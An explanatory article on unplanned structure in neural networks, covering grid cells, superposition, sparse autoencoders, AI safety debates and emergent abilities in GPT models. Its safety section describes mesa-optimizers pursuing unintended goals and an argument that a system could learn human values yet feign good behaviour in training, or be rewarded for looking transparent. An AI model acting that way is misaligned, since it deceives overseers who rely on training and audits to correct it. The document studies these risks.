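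A peer reviewer of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a 2026 survey of theories about the purpose of grid cells, raised a problem with using trained networks to study them. A trained network can help test whether grid cells serve a certain task if researchers know the brain's constraints, or help identify those constraints if they know the task. But a researcher who adjusts both until grid cells appear learns much less about either.

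### Varying what the task does not require

The dispute suggests a test for any claim that a structure emerged from a task. Researchers first decide what counts as doing the task, such as locating the animal to within 10 cm. They then vary everything else, including how the target encodes the answer, and look for the structure in every network that succeeds. They also need a baseline, such as smoothed noise, to show how often the structure would seem to appear by chance.

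The claim gains support if the structure persists across these changes, especially with targets that do not favour it. Three results count against it:

1. Networks without the structure do the task equally well.
2. A measurable property of the structure, such as its spacing, follows a setting that the designer chose.
3. The structure still forms when the designer keeps that setting but removes the task.

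The grids from centre-surround targets fail in all three ways. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that researchers would probably never have predicted grid cells from path-integrating networks if biologists had not already discovered them. Researchers who know which pattern they hope to see can easily keep the settings that produce it, so this doesn't mean anyone planted the grids on purpose.

All learned structure depends on some design choice, so requiring a structure to survive every change to the design would be too strict. For example, OpenAI chose product reviews to encourage its network to learn about sentiment, but that choice did not specify a single sentiment unit. Dependence on a choice most weakens the claim that a structure was unplanned when the choice already contains the pattern, as a centre-surround target contains a preferred spacing. Dropout is a more general constraint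 that contains neither a spacing nor a lattice. If such a constraint is necessary, the structure comes from the task and the constraint together.

By this standard, Cueva and Wei's rectangular lattices may be better evidence of emergence than the more realistic hexagonal ones that followed. Their coordinates, noise and penalty on activity do not specify a lattice either. But the lattices changed with the shape of the arena, so the walls probably supplied part of the pattern. Training many variants of their design, with and without walls, would show how much the walls contributed.

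## Whether a concept sits in one unit or across many

The sentiment neuron, the bed unit, the Spider-Man unit and the grid-like units are all single units, and researchers found most of them by examining a network's units one at a time. That search makes sense if a network tends to represent each concept in its own unit. But a network may instead represent concepts as directions, which are weighted combinations of units, and only some of these directions happen to coincide with a single unit.

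### A rotation that hides a unit

Suppose a layer has two units. The activation $u_1$ is 1 if a picture contains a dog and 0 otherwise, and $u_2$ does the same for cars. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$r_1 = \frac{u_1-u_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

| Picture | Original units | Rotated units |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
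| Dog and car | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

After the rotation, no single unit represents the dog. The first rotated unit has the same value for a picture with both objects as for one with neither, and the second has the same value for a dog alone as for a car alone. But the information is all still there, since $(r_1+r_2)/\sqrt2$ equals $u_1$. A linear probe could recover it exactly, and the next layer's weights could undo the rotation, so the network's output would stay the same.

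The choice of axes for word vectors is arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that transforming all the vectors and applying the reverse transformation to the weights that follow would leave the model identical. Researchers therefore look for a gender direction rather than a gender coordinate.

Most layers of an image network are different because rectification acts on each unit separately. It would turn the −0.71 in the table into 0. A picture with a dog and a car would still give (0, 1.41), but so would a picture that activated only the original car unit, twice as strongly, and the next layer would receive the same input from both. Such a layer therefore has what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, which makes concepts more likely to line up with units but does not guarantee it.

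### Do units mean more than random directions?

In an early test of whether individual units represent concepts, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that activated a unit most strongly, then did the same for random directions in the space of activations. In a network that read handwritten digits, the top images for one random direction all had a loop at the lower left. Random directions in AlexNet also gave sets of photographs with something in common. The researchers concluded that the space of activations as a whole, not the individual units, holds most of the meaning.

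They judged this by eye from a few rows of top images, without scoring the results. In 2017, Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison with their automatic overlap score. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet and counted how many different concepts had a matching unit. The number fell by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it gradually. The rotated layer was as useful as the original for recognising scenes, because the next layer could undo the rotation. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* also reports a significant drop for a second network.

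The two studies are compatible because they set different standards. In the dog and car example, the pictures that activate the first rotated unit most strongly all show a dog alone, so someone who saw only those pictures would call it a dog detector. The overlap score also counts the pictures with both a dog and a car, where the unit is at 0, so it would reveal that the unit mixes the two concepts. *Feature Visualization* fits both results, reporting that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than units did.

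In these image networks, individual units therefore match concepts better than random directions do, at least for the concepts on Bau's list. But similar-looking top images for a unit are weak evidence of this, since a random direction can produce them too.

### How much selective units matter

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that removing a highly selective unit did no unusual damage, although it should have if the network relied on one unit per concept. In a network that recognised digits, a unit's selectivity for a class had a correlation of only 0.095 with its importance. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was negative, but this came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

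The same study found that networks depend more on individual units when they memorise. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as the researchers removed units. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled pictures, the five that did best on new pictures also withstood removals better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made units less selective for single classes but more informative about the classes overall.

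The researchers warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading, but accuracy averaged across categories hides losses like those from removing the bed unit. Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups. Removing the five most important units for a scene category lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had almost no effect.

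These results fit a layer in which each category depends on a modest group of units and most units contribute to several categories, not one with an indispensable unit for each concept. The sentiment neuron was not indispensable either, since a classifier did almost as well without it.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many units do not represent a single concept. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a unit for which the image synthesized to activate it was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. A unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues ruled out a subtle feature common to all three because the images synthesized for this unit contained separate whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

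Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Polysemantic units make it much harder to work out what a network does from its weights. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

Polysemantic units seem to be even more common in language models. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites work in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 units in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) accounted for more than half of the variation in their unit's activation. GPT-4 may have missed simple explanations for some of the other units, but it would have to have missed a great many for single-concept units to be the norm.

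### Packing more features than units

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. A space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. If each feature has one of these nearly perpendicular directions, the features can't all line up with individual units, so most units respond to several features.

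Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can arise in a very small network. Its input is a list of features $x_i$, each of which is absent (0) with probability $S$ and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into fewer numbers, $h = Wx$, and then tries to recover it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

ReLU is the rectifier, $b$ is a list of adjustable constants, and $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$.

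Without the rectifier, the loss behaves approximately like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference between features that share space. Take two equally important features, A and B, and a single hidden unit. If the unit represents only A, then $W = (1, 0)$ and the loss is 1. If A raises the unit's activation and B lowers it, then $W = (1, -1)$ and the loss is 2. The network therefore represents only A, because sharing the unit gives a higher loss.

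The rectifier reverses this when features are rare. If only A is present, at full strength, the shared unit is at 1. The output for A is then 1, and the output for B would be −1, which the rectifier turns into the correct answer, 0. The same method works when only B is present. The network fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each feature occurs independently in 10% of inputs, that happens in 1% of inputs. A unit that represented only A would miss B in 10% of inputs.

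With five features of different importance and two hidden units, the solution depended on how rare the features were:

| How often each feature was absent | What the network represented |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | Four features, as two pairs of opposites |
| 90% of the time | All five, as a pentagon |

In a regular pentagon with arms of length 1, each feature adds about 0.31 to the outputs for its two neighbours. The rectifier can't remove this interference by itself, but a negative constant in $b$ can cancel it. In related experiments, small changes in a feature's rarity or importance abruptly switched it between being ignored, sharing space with other features and having its own dimension.

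Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks contain both pressures, with rectification favouring features that align with single units and superposition favouring features spread across several. This would explain why InceptionV1 has clean curve detectors as well as a unit that responds to both cats and cars. But in the toy network, the researchers chose the features and how often they occurred, and they wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

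Directions may not fully describe how a network represents concepts either, because the size of a layer's activations can also change what the network does with them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling up all of a layer's activations keeps their direction the same but can switch later units on or off.

### Searching for directions with sparse autoencoders

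If features lie along directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they represent. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations $x$ of the first. It computes a much longer list of numbers, $z$, and uses it to rebuild $x$:

$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

In the standard version, training minimises

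$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The second term is again an L1 penalty, which here keeps most entries of $z$ at zero for each input. Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is a candidate direction, and researchers interpret it by looking at the inputs for which the corresponding entry of $z$ is high. The vector $z$ is typically 16 to 64 times as long as $x$.

In 2023, researchers applied early autoencoders to small language models and found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, among other things. By 2024, researchers had scaled the method up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes this history and a series of critiques from 2025. According to these critiques, the features depend heavily on the autoencoder's settings and random starting weights, generalise poorly across tasks and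 have disappointed in practical applications.

Korznikov and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 units, enough for one per feature. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones.

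The researchers then trained autoencoders on two real language models, Gemma and Llama, and compared them with restricted versions. In one version the columns of $W^{\text{dec}}$ stayed fixed at random directions. In another they could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The restricted versions did nearly as well:

| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
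|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's output precisely | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This is a serious problem for anyone who cites such scores as proof that an autoencoder has found a model's real features. It does not show that trained autoencoders learn nothing, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a column to turn by 37 degrees, enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point. The less restricted version could therefore have learned a good deal. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that an autoencoder can function well even if its features are not reproducible.

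The critiques apply more to the use of autoencoders to find directions than to the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Tigges and colleagues found their sentiment direction without an autoencoder. Their ablation test is better evidence than a high interpretability score, because random directions can also score well.

### A biased sample of what networks learn

Examining units one at a time finds only concepts that correspond to single units. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that their method relies on interpretable units forming during training. Such methods miss concepts spread across many units, however much the network uses them. This may be why OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco unit in CLIP.

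Probes detect only the concepts researchers think to test for, so a disproportionate share of the surprises came from inspecting individual units. The best-known discoveries are therefore a skewed sample. They probably overstate how often a concept has its own unit, and they can't show how many other concepts a network has learned. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to search for unexpected directions, but in the artificial test the autoencoders mostly missed rare directions.

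## How AI safety researchers read these findings at the time

AI safety researchers study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including future systems more capable than people. From about 2015, some of them used word vectors, Go programs and units that responded to cats or trees as evidence of what such systems would be like. Some hoped that networks would learn human concepts, and perhaps human values, by themselves. Others feared that training would produce goals nobody had chosen. Much of the discussion took place on two online forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Some of the best objections are in the replies there, and many are based on the idea that a network can represent a concept without having it as a goal or applying it as a person would.

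### Word vectors and human concepts

Some AI safety researchers had long worried that an AI might divide up the world in ways alien to people. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even a rule like "stay within this lead box" is hard to define, and that an AI taught by feedback might generalise differently from a human. In *Concept Safety*, a LessWrong post of 14 April 2015, Sotala responded with evidence from word vectors.

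Sotala hypothesised that there is a best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task, and that learners tend to find it. An AI and a human might then arrive at similar concepts by different means. His example was the gender direction. A network that has to accept "the king sat on his throne" and reject "the king sat on her throne" benefits from representing gender. He also described networks that place pictures among word vectors, and could put pictures of cats near the word "cat" even if their training pictures had included no cats.

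He raised the main objection himself, that word vectors come from human text and so may simply copy how people describe the world, and he called the evidence only "mildly suggestive". The later explanation of word analogies strengthens this objection, because it traces the gender direction to how often words such as "her" and "beard" appear near other words. Word vectors therefore show what a learner can absorb from human text, but little about what it would learn without such text. They also absorb links that people would not endorse, such as the one between "nurse" and women.

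The replies raised further problems:

- A commenter called Houshalter wrote, "The AI understands what you mean, it just doesn't care." Sotala answered that he wanted to express the AI's goals in terms of the shared concepts, but he described his proposal as "hacking at the edges" of the problem.
- Another commenter, orthonormal, worried about cases outside all human experience, such as those that new technology might create. Two concepts can agree on every familiar case and differ on these, and an AI searching for the best action may pick exactly such a case.
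- Paul Christiano, also a safety researcher, asked readers to imagine knowing what a person would do in every possible situation. They would still have to work out which outcomes the person considers good, because behaviour also reflects mistakes and limited thinking.

The ring attack on KataGo, which relies on positions that rarely come up in ordinary games, later gave orthonormal's objection a concrete example.

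Sotala had made a related case in an academic paper, which he announced in *My new paper*. One reader thought he meant that people could specify a concept without defining it, and gave Google's 2012 "discovery of cats" as an example. The best cat unit in that network, which was trained on YouTube frames, was only ten percentage points more accurate than always answering "no", so an AI that relied on it to decide what to protect would miss many cats.

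*AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $20,000 for Sotala to study whether AI systems can learn concepts as humans do, with a particular interest in deep learning.

### The research agendas of 2016

Two research agendas published in 2016 set out problems for safety researchers working on machine learning, but neither treated unplanned internal structure as a separate topic.

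In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) sorted accidents by cause. The designers may have chosen the wrong objective or be unable to check the right one often enough, or the system may learn badly from poor data. As an example of the first cause, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. One of the paper's five problems concerns inputs unlike the training data. This category would include the network that seemed to have learned that dumbbells come with arms, but would treat the case as an error in the network's output. The paper also mentioned "goal transparency", meaning that an observer could infer a robot's goal from its actions.

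The other agenda, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, listed eight research topics (Taylor and colleagues, 2016). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the first was to make systems report when their training data leave the right answer open, and the third was to train systems to help a human overseer assess them. A talk on the agenda, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), listed six problems with highly capable systems, including side effects and actions that are hard to evaluate. Again, none of these problems was about unplanned structure that a network might contain.

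The first agenda omitted the findings even though Chris Olah, one of its two lead authors, had helped make the dumbbell images a year earlier. A likely reason is that Amodei and colleagues were most concerned about systems that act on the world. They thought systems that only give people recommendations usually have limited potential for harm, and most of the networks researchers had looked inside by then only labelled pictures or predicted text. MIRI had another reason to pay the findings little attention. *MIRI update and fundraising case* describes it as relatively pessimistic about giving advanced AI the aims its designers intend without methods more principled than the machine learning of the time.

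### AlphaGo Zero and human knowledge

In October 2017 AlphaGo Zero revived a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and the economist Robin Hanson over whether a single AI system might improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took the new program as evidence for his side.

As Yudkowsky recalled it, Hanson had expected AI to advance through accumulated knowledge of particular fields and through specialised components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, was simple and built by a single laboratory. It discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. Yudkowsky also stressed that Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human in about two years, without redesigning themselves. He granted that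 Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI.

Hanson replied that computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and doubted that it was the last one needed. He argued that abilities as broad as those of the whole economy would require complicated combinations of many tools, so one system built mainly from a single tool was little evidence either way. A reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had made much of the hand-written detail in earlier game programs unnecessary, which seemed at least weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

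AlphaGo Zero showed that human knowledge of a field can be a much weaker barrier than people assumed, and AlphaZero repeated this in chess. But both programs had exact rules and could play millions of games at no risk, which is impossible in a field like medicine. Success in Go therefore could not settle how fast a system would gain broad abilities.

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about AlphaGo Zero's performance, not its internal structure. It rediscovered several standard human corner sequences as it improved, and this learned structure complicates the idea that it had moved beyond human knowledge.

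### Goals that nobody specified

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described a more specific danger in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for good weights. If gradient descent produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

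Programmers write the training objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective led to good performance in training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the risk that the two differ with an agent rewarded for reaching the door of a maze. If every door in training is red, the agent earns the same reward whether it learns to reach doors or to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to reach red things would navigate competently to a red object instead of the door. The researchers coined the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of matching the mesa-objective to the training objective.

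"Risks from Learned Optimization" introduced the idea of mesa-optimization using examples of planning networks with a built-in search and recurrent networks that had learned optimization algorithms. It did not use the sentiment neuron or object detectors as examples. It also stated that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers, which excludes many of the networks in which researchers had found unplanned structure.

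The findings available in 2019 support part of the worry that networks will learn unintended goals. A network that uses arms as evidence of a dumbbell makes the same kind of mistake as the agent that goes for red objects, because its training never separated arms from dumbbells. The sentiment neuron shows that training can produce an organised component that the objective does not specify, but nobody has shown that the network searches for ways to make reviews favourable. A learned concept is therefore weak evidence that a network will also learn a goal.

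Researchers later found look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero's policy network, which is a closer example of learned search, although the network was trained to predict the results of a real search. The finding makes learned search more plausible than it was in 2019, but it is not evidence that the network has a goal other than winning at chess.

### Inspecting a network before trusting it

Whether a network is an optimizer in this sense depends on its internal structure, so researchers cannot tell from its behaviour alone. Olah thought that people could learn to read that structure. Hubinger (2019) summarised Olah's reasons in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* on 1 November, and Olah replied that the summary was "pretty accurate". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.)

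Chris Olah saw auditing as the most important benefit of interpretability. Developers could examine a trained network before releasing it, and discard it if it had learned something dangerous. His team at OpenAI practised with a game in which one researcher altered a network, for example by making it label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher then had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

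Olah hoped that understanding networks would let people design them deliberately, and that trainers could give feedback on how a network reached an answer. A more speculative idea was "microscope AI", in which researchers would train a network to predict data, study what it had learned and act on that knowledge themselves, so the AI would never need to act.

Olah was optimistic because he believed that networks learn meaningful features, and that people willing to inspect every neuron could eventually turn a network into readable code, though it might be as long as the code for the Linux operating system. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah and later led the CLIP study, proposed in the comments a demanding standard that the readable version should be able to replace the original network without losing accuracy. The hand-set curve detectors of 2021 were a step in this direction, but only for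 one family of units.

Olah also expected networks to become easier to read as they improved. He thought weak networks lack the capacity for the right concepts and rely on confused ones, and he had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He guessed that this trend would continue until about human-level performance, after which the concepts would become increasingly alien. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Berkeley, independently reached a similar view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, he put the chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people at roughly 90%, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. He had several reasons for that figure, so it does not measure his confidence in readable concepts.

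Daniel Filan, another safety researcher, later reviewed the post and doubted this part of the argument. He did not think human-like concepts in image classifiers were strong evidence for it, because nobody could yet explain how the networks constructed them. A network might also use simple concepts that are hard to recover from its weights, just as neuroscientists struggle to identify a person's concepts from the brain's wiring. He did not expect inspecting every neuron by hand to scale to larger systems. On microscope AI, he noted that Go players had learned a great deal from strong programs' moves but, as far as he knew, nothing from their internals.

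Later cases support both men. Examining CLIP's units led Goh and colleagues to some of the typographic attacks, the kind of discovery Olah hoped for. But the probes for Go terms did not reveal the vulnerability to the ring attack, so auditors who look only for familiar concepts can miss a serious flaw. The attempt to teach AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters came closer to microscope AI, but its results were inconclusive.

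None of these networks actively tried to deceive the tools used to study them. Hubinger warned that auditing might fail on a system that did. Using the tools during training could also reward a network for looking transparent when it is not.

### From tree units to human values

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 12 August 2020) made the boldest hopeful argument. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all there is to know about the trees, but no simple part of it stands for "tree". Trained networks, however, often represent "tree" with a single unit, channel or direction. Wentworth's explanation was that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops details such as the position of each molecule. A system with limited capacity needs such summaries to make predictions.

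He thought human values might work in the same way, and his argument had two steps:

1. A network trained only to predict would develop a simple representation of human values. He gave this a probability of about 70%.
2. Developers would then train a system on examples of what people want, with access to the first network. The examples would be imperfect, but the system might find it easiest to use the existing representation of values. If the first step succeeded, he gave this about 10–20%.

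Multiplying the two probabilities gives 7–14%, in line with Wentworth's overall estimate of about 10%. The second step is less likely because the examples have to be good enough to point to human values, but too noisy for the system to learn how people produced them. Otherwise the system could score better by predicting the raters, including their mistakes. Wentworth was not sure any data would meet both conditions.

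The evidence for the first step is weaker than a 70% estimate suggests. Even trees don't always have a simple representation. The generator of church scenes could still produce many of them without the 20 units that best matched trees. Researchers could check those units against pictures of trees, but there is no agreed set of examples of human values to check against. Wentworth acknowledged that people might not recognise the representation if they saw it. In the comments, he said he was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, but "much less confident" that values themselves are.

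Hubinger, commenting as evhub, made the most damaging objection, arguing that a system might learn exactly what people value as part of its model of the world while pursuing something else. It could then use that knowledge to appear well behaved during training. On this view, an accurate representation of human values might even make deception easier. Wentworth agreed with most of this and had already named deception in his post as the failure he most expected.

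None of the unit studies could distinguish between these possibilities, because a unit that tracks a concept would look much the same in both cases. A better test would be to change the representation in a system that acts and see whether its choices change accordingly. Researchers did this with the DeepMind navigation agent. When they replaced its stored code for a goal location, it went to the new location. But its designers had built it to store and use such codes, whereas Wentworth needed a system to adopt a representation as its goal without being built to do so.

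### The reaction to CLIP

The article on CLIP's multimodal neurons reached both forums in 2021. The person who posted it wrote that the result should not be very surprising after GPT-3 and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, but that it felt uncomfortably close to a network that understands abstract concepts, and therefore to AGI. The same post mentioned the typographic attacks, which are evidence against such understanding because they show how easily CLIP could mistake a written word for the thing it names. CLIP only matches pictures with text, so its neurons were little evidence that a system able to plan or act was near.

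In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah discussed what it means for networks to learn concepts such as superheroes. He said that if an alien organism with the same abilities had landed on Earth, everybody would be rushing to find out how it worked.

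## From learned structure to capabilities discovered after training

The sentiment neuron encouraged OpenAI's researchers to think that large next-step predictors would learn useful representations. In a 2017 post, OpenAI suggested testing whether training on text more varied than reviews would produce equally good representations of broader subjects. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, who had both worked on the sentiment network, pursued this with the GPT models. Within three years, the approach led to a model that could add three-digit numbers and answer trivia questions, though neither task was part of its training objective.

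### GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They wanted a representation that would transfer to many language tasks with little adaptation. They trained a transformer to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it further on labelled examples of each task (fine-tuning). It set new records on 9 of 12 tasks. On the Stanford film-review sentences it reached 91.3%, below the 93.2% of a multiplicative LSTM, the same type of network as the one that had contained the sentiment neuron.

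To explain why this worked, they also hypothesized that a network learns to perform many of these tasks because doing so helps it predict text. They tested this on four tasks without fine-tuning the model. For sentiment, they added the word "very" to the end of a sentence and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next. Performance on these tests rose steadily as the model trained on the books. They could read the answers from the model's ordinary output, whereas in 2017 the researchers had needed labelled reviews to train a classifier on the network's units.

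Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, made that hypothesis the main subject of the GPT-2 paper in 2019. Their "speculation", as they called it, was that a large enough model would begin to perform the tasks demonstrated in its training text in order to predict that text better. An article that quotes a French sentence and then translates it, for example, is a small translation lesson. They therefore collected about 8 million varied web pages and trained a model with 1.5 billion weights. Without any fine-tuning, it gave these results:

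| Task | What the researchers put in the input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | The passage and the conversation so far | 55 out of 100, against 89 for people |
| Summarising news | The article, then "TL;DR:" | Barely better than three random sentences from the article |
| French to English | Example sentence pairs | 11.5 on a standard score, against 33.5 for the best system trained without translated examples |
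| Trivia | Example questions and answers | 4.1% correct |

"TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") often introduces a summary on web pages. Leaving out this hint lowered the summary score by 6.4 points, so the model's behaviour depended on it.

Radford and colleagues had expected the model to learn some tasks, but its translation from French surprised them because they had removed non-English pages from the training data. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of training text, roughly 500 times less than earlier research on unsupervised translation had typically used. In its announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed possible misuses such as fake news articles and added that there might be others "we can't yet anticipate".

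Prediction loss had fallen smoothly as language models grew, so Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, thought that in-context learning might improve strongly too. In-context learning means picking up a task from instructions or examples in the input, without any change to the weights. The researchers trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and tested it on more than two dozen datasets and on new tasks such as unscrambling words.

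Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with model size, as expected, and it rose faster when the input contained examples. But the researchers could not tell from this general expectation which tasks would go well. GPT-3 matched or beat some fine-tuned systems, yet did poorly on some tests of reading and of whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues also left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one that it met during training.

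### Why an open output matters

A scene classifier has one output for each scene category. Its lamp-detecting units help it choose between categories, but its outputs don't show where the lamps are. Getting that information requires finding the units inside the network and reading their activations, so the learned structure doesn't let an ordinary user do anything new.

The GPT-2 paper describes the difference in terms of probabilities. A system for one task estimates $p(\text{output}\mid\text{input})$, while a general system has to estimate

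$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{input},\text{task}).$$

A user can specify a task in a language model's input by describing it in words or showing examples, and the output can be any text. The user can therefore try to elicit anything the model has learned without knowing where it lies in the network.

Some of the earlier networks were partly open in this way. CLIP accepts any caption as a category, so its learned ability to read affected its answers without anyone manipulating individual units. The sentiment network could write any string of characters, but it had trained only on product reviews, so it had far fewer abilities to elicit. A network needs varied training text as well as an open output to have a wide range of hidden abilities.

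Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, give the example of AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. With the right inputs, players got the model to discuss any topic. The researchers also found, to their surprise, that language models could act as simple recommendation systems, and that larger models did this better. They warned that even after training, a model's creators may not know most of its capabilities.

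Some abilities are still hard to find even when a model's output is open-ended. If testers had only tried GPT-2 without the prompt "TL;DR:", they would have underestimated its ability to summarise. A failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, just as failing to find a San Francisco unit was weak evidence about what CLIP could recognise.

### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

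Ganguli and colleagues contrasted large models' prediction loss with their scores on particular tasks. The loss falls along a power law, a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, as developers increase model size, data and computing power together. But the score on a particular task can stay near zero as models grow and then rise sharply. GPT-3's accuracy at adding three-digit numbers was below 1% for versions with fewer than 6 billion weights, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion weights and 60% at 280 billion.

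A model can improve greatly at one task while its average loss barely changes, because any single task is a tiny part of what the loss measures. Suppose that one prediction in a million completes a sum, and that the model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 80%. The loss on that prediction falls by 6.3 bits, but the average loss falls by only about six millionths of a bit, which is too little to notice in the overall curve.

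Also in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, who had also led the critique of grid cells in trained networks, argued with Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a three-digit answer right with probability $p^3$. Working backwards from GPT-3's scores gives:

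| Size of model | Whole answer correct | Accuracy per digit that would produce this |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion weights | Below 1% | Below 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

Accuracy per digit roughly doubles at each step, while the exact-match score rises about tenfold. These numbers are only illustrative, since some sums have four digits and language models split numbers into irregular pieces. OpenAI also trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion weights, so even a gradual rise over that range would look like a jump.

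The multiplication argument doesn't apply to Gopher's test, where each answer is a single choice. Schaeffer's group made a related argument that a multiple-choice score changes only when the right option overtakes the others, though that option's probability may have been rising for some time. They also chose scores that made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly. Wei and colleagues had already accepted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, but doubted that it explained every case.

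Schaeffer's group made a strong case that a sharp curve does not prove a sudden change inside the model. This helps with forecasting because a finer score can show progress while the exact-match score is still near zero. But developers can only apply a finer score to a task that someone has thought to test, so it would not have revealed GPT-2's French to researchers who believed they had removed French from the training data. The exact-match score is also still the relevant measure for someone who needs a correct sum.

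### Did the early findings foreshadow this?

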